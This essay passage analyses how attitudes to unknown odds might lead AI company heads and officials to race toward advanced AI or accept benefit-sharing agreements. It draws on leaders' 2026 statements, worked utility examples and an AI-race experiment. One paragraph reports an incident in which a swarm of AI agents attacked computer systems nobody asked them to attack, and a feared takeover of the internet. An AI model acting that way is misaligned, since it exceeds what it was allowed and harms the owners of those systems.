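The head of an AI company or a government can race rivals to very advanced AI or agree to share its benefits. Racing brings a small, unknown chance of dominance, meaning a lasting lead over every rival. Sharing means giving up that chance by joining an agreement that guarantees each party some of the benefits. No leader faces a choice this simple, but it isolates the effect of ambiguity attitudes. If two leaders have the same best guess about the odds, the one who likes unknown odds should be keener to race than the one who dislikes them.

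No published study appears to have measured ambiguity attitudes among the heads of AI companies or the officials who set AI policy. The closest is NC State's *Executive Perceptions of AI Opportunities and Risks* (2026), a survey of 1,735 executives from many industries. It measures their beliefs about AI's opportunities and risks, not their attitudes to ambiguity, and few of them run companies that build advanced AI. Any prediction therefore has to combine studies of other people with what AI leaders say and do.

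### What AI leaders have said

In 2026 several leaders moved toward slowing down. In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake, Quartz (2026) reported. In July, according to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientist of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

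In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must start slowing down now, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because, in an incident involving OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, endorsed the essay within nine hours. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, in a post that Reece (2026) reproduces in *Pacing the frontier*.

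None of them offered to stop. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

In 2025 Amodei gave a 25% chance that AI would turn out very badly, and Musk put the chance of annihilation at about 20%. But in his November essay, Amodei rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what the builders do. The executives March and Shapira described made much the same point when they denied that business was gambling. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, disagreed and left the industry,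 accusing them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026).

Leaders are much less specific about winning, and none of these statements includes a probability of coming first. In January, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out this passage as the bleakest in the essay. *Trump says developing AI is a critical race, downplaying fears* (Feng and Martínez, 2026) reports that President Trump has presented AI as a critical race against China. He has also blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers.

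On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed on a one-page accord under which the industry polices itself. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding".

### Why their words are weak evidence

A call for a slowdown is mostly evidence of what the caller believes about the risk, because someone who thinks catastrophe is likely will want to slow down however they feel about unknown odds. The call may also serve the caller's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei made his proposal, and a slowdown that binds everyone protects whoever is ahead. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government.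 He said that refusing would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the companies already in the market. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning may reflect legal advice as much as anyone's fears.

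The public record also leaves out leaders who keep quiet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (July 2025) reported that the leaders of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, do not discuss extreme risks. If worried leaders talk more than others do, public statements make the whole group look more cautious than it is.

Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. Altman put off selling OpenAI's shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions", and Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators before anyone required it to. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Neither company gave up a chance of dominance for a guaranteed share, so we can't infer an attitude to ambiguity from either decision.

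### A race with a one-in-ten chance of winning

Suppose a leader values dominance at 1 and losing the race at 0. The leader's best guess is a 10% chance of winning, but the true chance is unknown. Assume also that the leader values known risks by expected utility, so a known 10% chance would be worth 0.10.

If this leader has the indexes from the first section's worked example (0.4 for insensitivity and 0.1 for aversion), the ambiguous 10% chance counts as 21%. The leader therefore values the race at 0.21 and would refuse a guaranteed share worth 0.15, which an ambiguity-neutral leader, who values the race at 0.10, would accept. The two would disagree about any share worth between 0.10 and 0.21, although they have the same beliefs and the same attitude to known risks.

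The result depends heavily on the indexes:

| Leader | Insensitivity (a) | Aversion (b) | Ambiguous 10% counts as | Ambiguous 50% counts as | Prefers ambiguity below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.4 | 0.1 | 21% | 45% | 37.5% |
| Less insensitive | 0.2 | 0.1 | 13% | 45% | 25% |
| Close to the American physicians | 0.8 | 0.17 | 33.5% | 41.5% | 39% |
| Likes betting on own skill | 0.4 | −0.2 | 36% | 60% | 75% |

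The less insensitive leader would accept the 0.15 share and the other three would refuse it. At even odds, the first three would settle for slightly less than a neutral leader would, and only the last would demand more. (An aversion index of −0.2 is about what Abdellaoui and colleagues found when people bet on their own results in an easy test.)

The values in this example measure satisfaction, not money. If someone's satisfaction rises with the square root of what they get, 15% of the benefits is worth √0.15 ≈ 0.39, and every leader in the table would take it. The neutral leader would need just over 1% of the benefits (0.10²), and the leader in the worked example about 4.4% (0.21²). Ambiguity would therefore make little difference to a leader who mainly wanted wealth, because a modest share of a very large prize would satisfy them. It matters more to someone who wants to be first, or to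 decide how the world uses AI, because neither of those is easy to divide.

Real agreements can also fail. Suppose this one has a vague 80% chance of holding. The neutral leader values it at 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12, still more than the race is worth to them. The other leader treats 80% like 63% and values the agreement at about 0.09, less than half of what they think the race is worth. Insensitivity makes the long shot look better and the fairly reliable agreement look worse, so verifying that rivals comply might persuade such a leader more than a bigger share would.

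### Adding a 10% chance of catastrophe

Racing may also bring a 10% chance of catastrophe, with a value of −L. If L is 2, for example, the catastrophe is twice as bad as dominance is good. We assume that the leader weighs gains and losses separately and converts the likelihoods of both in the same way.

Suppose first that the agreement would remove the danger completely. The race is worth 0.21 − 0.21L to this leader and the agreement is worth 0.15, so the leader races only if

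0.21 − 0.21L > 0.15, or L < 0.29.

This leader would therefore accept even if the catastrophe were only a third as bad as dominance is good. A consistent pessimist, who treats an ambiguous 10% chance of a loss like a known 31% chance, would accept once L passed 0.19.

Now suppose that the agreement would only lower the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 8%, because some developers stay outside it. The leader treats 10% like 21% and 8% like 19.8%, so a cut of two percentage points feels like 1.2. Racing is better if

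(0.21 − 0.15) − (0.21 − 0.198)L > 0, or L < 5.

This time the leader races unless the catastrophe is more than five times as bad as dominance is good. The pessimist has the same threshold, because pessimism raises both figures equally. A neutral leader accepts the agreement in both cases, whatever the value of L.

Overweighting an unlikely catastrophe therefore makes leaders cautious only when they can make the catastrophe impossible or nearly impossible. When it might happen anyway, insensitivity makes a partial reduction in the risk seem too small to be worthwhile. Amodei's remark about China describes this second situation, since one country's restraint leaves much of the danger in place. However, many people would consider human extinction far more than five times as bad as dominance is good, and a leader who shared that view would accept even the partial agreement.

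### Which way the evidence points

The best evidence for attraction to the race comes from studies of choices about unlikely gains. Most of the Americans surveyed by Dimmock and colleagues preferred unknown odds to a known one-in-ten chance of winning. Most of Kocher and colleagues' participants also preferred unknown odds when a bet would probably lose, although they couldn't refuse to play.

AI leaders probably also see the race as a contest of skill. Heath and Tversky found that people preferred to bet on their own unlikely predictions when they felt knowledgeable, and founders of AI companies have good reason to feel knowledgeable about AI. The Chinese executives whom Holm and colleagues studied were somewhat more willing than others to compete against three rivals, so uncertainty about competitors may not deter AI leaders either.

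Falling behind can feel like a loss even to a company that is growing quickly. TIME's *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* quotes the view that "the biggest risk could be missing out". To someone who thinks this way, racing means a 90% chance of a loss. People who show the fourfold pattern prefer ambiguity about likely losses, so the leader in the worked example would treat that 90% like a known 69%. The evidence for this part of the pattern is weaker than that for unlikely gains.

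Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran an experiment closer to the real situation. They paired participants and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In every round, each player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice added to the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round.

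Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their risk attitudes, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. They did respond to each other. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development. When both players had just played safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This second result barely passes the 5% threshold (p = 0.048), and the pattern did not hold for players who had just chosen unsafe development.

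The researchers planned to test the effects of risk level and risk attitude, and examined race position only after finding neither effect, so the result needs to be replicated. Because participants knew the setback risks, the experiment provides no evidence of ambiguity seeking, but it suggests that a rival's behaviour can matter more than the danger. Participants also ignored the difference between 60% and 90%, which looks a lot like likelihood insensitivity.

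Other evidence points toward ambiguity aversion. A front-runner has moderate odds of winning, and at moderate odds most people prefer known chances, as did the climate negotiators in Paris and the actuaries in Berlin. Expertise seems to reduce insensitivity, and with it the appeal of long shots. People also avoid ambiguity more when others will see how their choice turned out, and reporters, investors and legislators watch AI leaders closely.

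The science of controlling very advanced AI is also unfamiliar to everyone, including the people who build it. Klein and colleagues found that people who accept vagueness about their own ability don't accept every other unknown in the same task. An AI leader might therefore enjoy not knowing who will win but dislike not knowing whether anyone can control the resulting AI. If so, asking about that leader's attitude to "AI risk" in general would give a misleading answer.

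### Predictions for four kinds of leader

Each percentage below is a judgement of how likely a good direct study would be to confirm the prediction.

| Leader | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard with about a 10% chance | Values the chance of dominance more because the odds are unknown | 70% |
| Front-runner with at least an even chance | Values the chance of dominance less because the odds are unknown | 55% |
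| Founder | Races more readily than a salaried chief executive with the same odds, mainly for reasons other than ambiguity | 65% |
| Official | Is more averse to ambiguity than a company head with the same odds | 60% |

A leader can fit two rows. Amodei, for example, co-founded the company that Karpf considers to be ahead.

The prediction for laggards deserves the most confidence because the general public's liking for ambiguous long shots, the skill experiments and the fear of falling behind all support it. Evidence from role-playing games also suggests that laggards take bigger gambles. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on Intelligence Rising, a game about AI whose organisers often saw countries that were behind start a conflict to stop a rival from locking in its lead. However, players in a game have no real population to protect. The main reason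 to doubt the prediction is that a laggard who knows the field well may be much less insensitive than the public. The less insensitive leader in the table above treated a 10% chance like only 13%.

A front-runner may still find ambiguity attractive. Five of the six companies that signed the White House accord compete to build the most advanced models (the sixth, Nvidia, mainly makes chips). The front-runner in a field of five might have only a 30% chance, which the leader in the worked example would treat like 33%. A government with only one serious rival is more likely to have odds above 37.5%, the point at which this leader switches from liking ambiguity to disliking it. But a front-runner who credits their lead to skill could like ambiguity even at even odds, as the last leader in the table does, so the prediction is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

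The studies in China and the Netherlands suggest fairly clearly that founders have ordinary attitudes to ambiguity when they bet outside their own field. But Koudstaal and colleagues found that founders are less loss averse than managers, and a founder who controls the votes has less to fear from a board. Both should make racing more attractive. Neither study included the founders of giant companies, and success on that scale may have selected for a taste for ambiguity.

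Officials must defend their decisions to people who had no say in them, and Levati and colleagues found that students became more averse to unknown odds in some groups where they might decide for someone else. The national security officials surveyed by Friedman and Zeckhauser were more inclined to wait when analysts disagreed and new information was unlikely to help. But if voters would forgive an accident more easily than a defeat by China, an official who feared blame would race. Trump's language suggests he expects to gain more from promising to win than from promising to be careful.

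### From €20 to control of a technology

Bets worth €20 are a better guide to ambiguity attitudes in such decisions than to risk aversion. They reveal little about how people value large sums, because €20 hardly changes anyone's life. But the value of the prize cancels out of a matching probability, which is the known chance that someone finds as good as a vague one. In theory, then, someone who finds a vague 10% chance of €20 as good as a known 21% chance should also find a vague 10% chance of dominance as good as a known 21% chance of it.

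That holds only if people weigh likelihoods the same way whatever the prize. The evidence gives this assumption some support, but covers only a tiny range of stakes. Baillon and Emirmahmutoglu found that students still overweighted rare events when the prize was €300, and von Gaudecker and colleagues found that measured attitudes helped to predict how much financial risk people took with their own savings. Nobody has tested stakes that could change the course of someone's life, let alone the course of a whole society.

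The two indexes probably also don't carry over to AI leaders equally well, because insensitivity, which makes long shots attractive, varies more with the topic than aversion does. Insensitivity was only about 0.15 among students in Rotterdam who had time to think, and AI leaders have had years to think. With an insensitivity index of 0.15 and an aversion index of 0.1, a vague 10% chance counts as only 11%, so the attraction to the race almost disappears. But for real events, physicians and investors had insensitivity indexes of around 0.8, which would make the attraction stronger than in the worked example. Based on these experiments, the attraction at very large stakes could be stronger or weaker, and there is no good way yet to tell which.

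The straight line also works poorly for chances below 5%, so the example can't be extended to a company with a 1% chance of dominance or to a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand.

The more insensitive Dutch participants were less likely to own a business, perhaps because they feared ruin, so insensitivity doesn't simply push people toward bold ventures. An AI leader may not fear ruin in the same way, since a founder who is already rich can still be rich after losing the race.

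### Overconfidence and the lack of an alternative

Leaders may race simply because they overrate their chances. Suppose the true chance of winning is 10% but the leader thinks it is 40%. A neutral leader with this belief values the race at 0.40 and refuses the 0.15 share. The leader in the worked example treats 40% like 39%, which is 29 percentage points above the true chance. Overconfidence adds 30 points and ambiguity attitude subtracts 1.

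So if leaders are very overconfident, their liking for ambiguous long shots may never affect their choices, because they don't think they are betting on a long shot. The experiments on test results and market entry also suggest that errors in belief usually matter more than ambiguity attitudes. The Chinese executives are a partial exception because they did not seem overconfident, but they were judging their skill at trivia, not their companies.

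A leader's response to a new forecast could show which of the two explanations applies. A vague forecast of about 10% should stop only the overconfident leader, while an exact one should also stop the ambiguity seeker, because it removes the ambiguity. Exact forecasts will rarely be possible in a race to build something new, so forecasters can correct a leader's overconfidence more easily than they can remove the ambiguity.

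A third explanation requires neither overconfidence nor ambiguity. A company that stops alone isn't guaranteed a share and may lose. If stopping is worth 0 and racing is worth 0.10, even a neutral leader with accurate beliefs does better by racing. Wioletta Dziuda and her co-authors model this problem. According to UChicago Harris's summary of their result, as more companies enter a race, each devotes more of its resources to speed and less to safety, although individually they may prefer to go slower. Clark's missing brake pedal and Amodei's worry about China both fit this explanation.

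Escaping the trap may be in the racers' own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a front-runner and a laggard country that each choose between racing and pausing. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from AI that nobody controls and uncertainty about the technology. If that harm is large enough compared with the winner's advantage, both could accept a moratorium out of self-interest. The model assumes the countries are rational, so it leaves out insensitivity, which could make a laggard hold on to a 10% chance that a rational player would trade away. But until someone offers an agreement that would also bind the other racers, a leader's decision to keep racing is not evidence of a taste for unknown odds.
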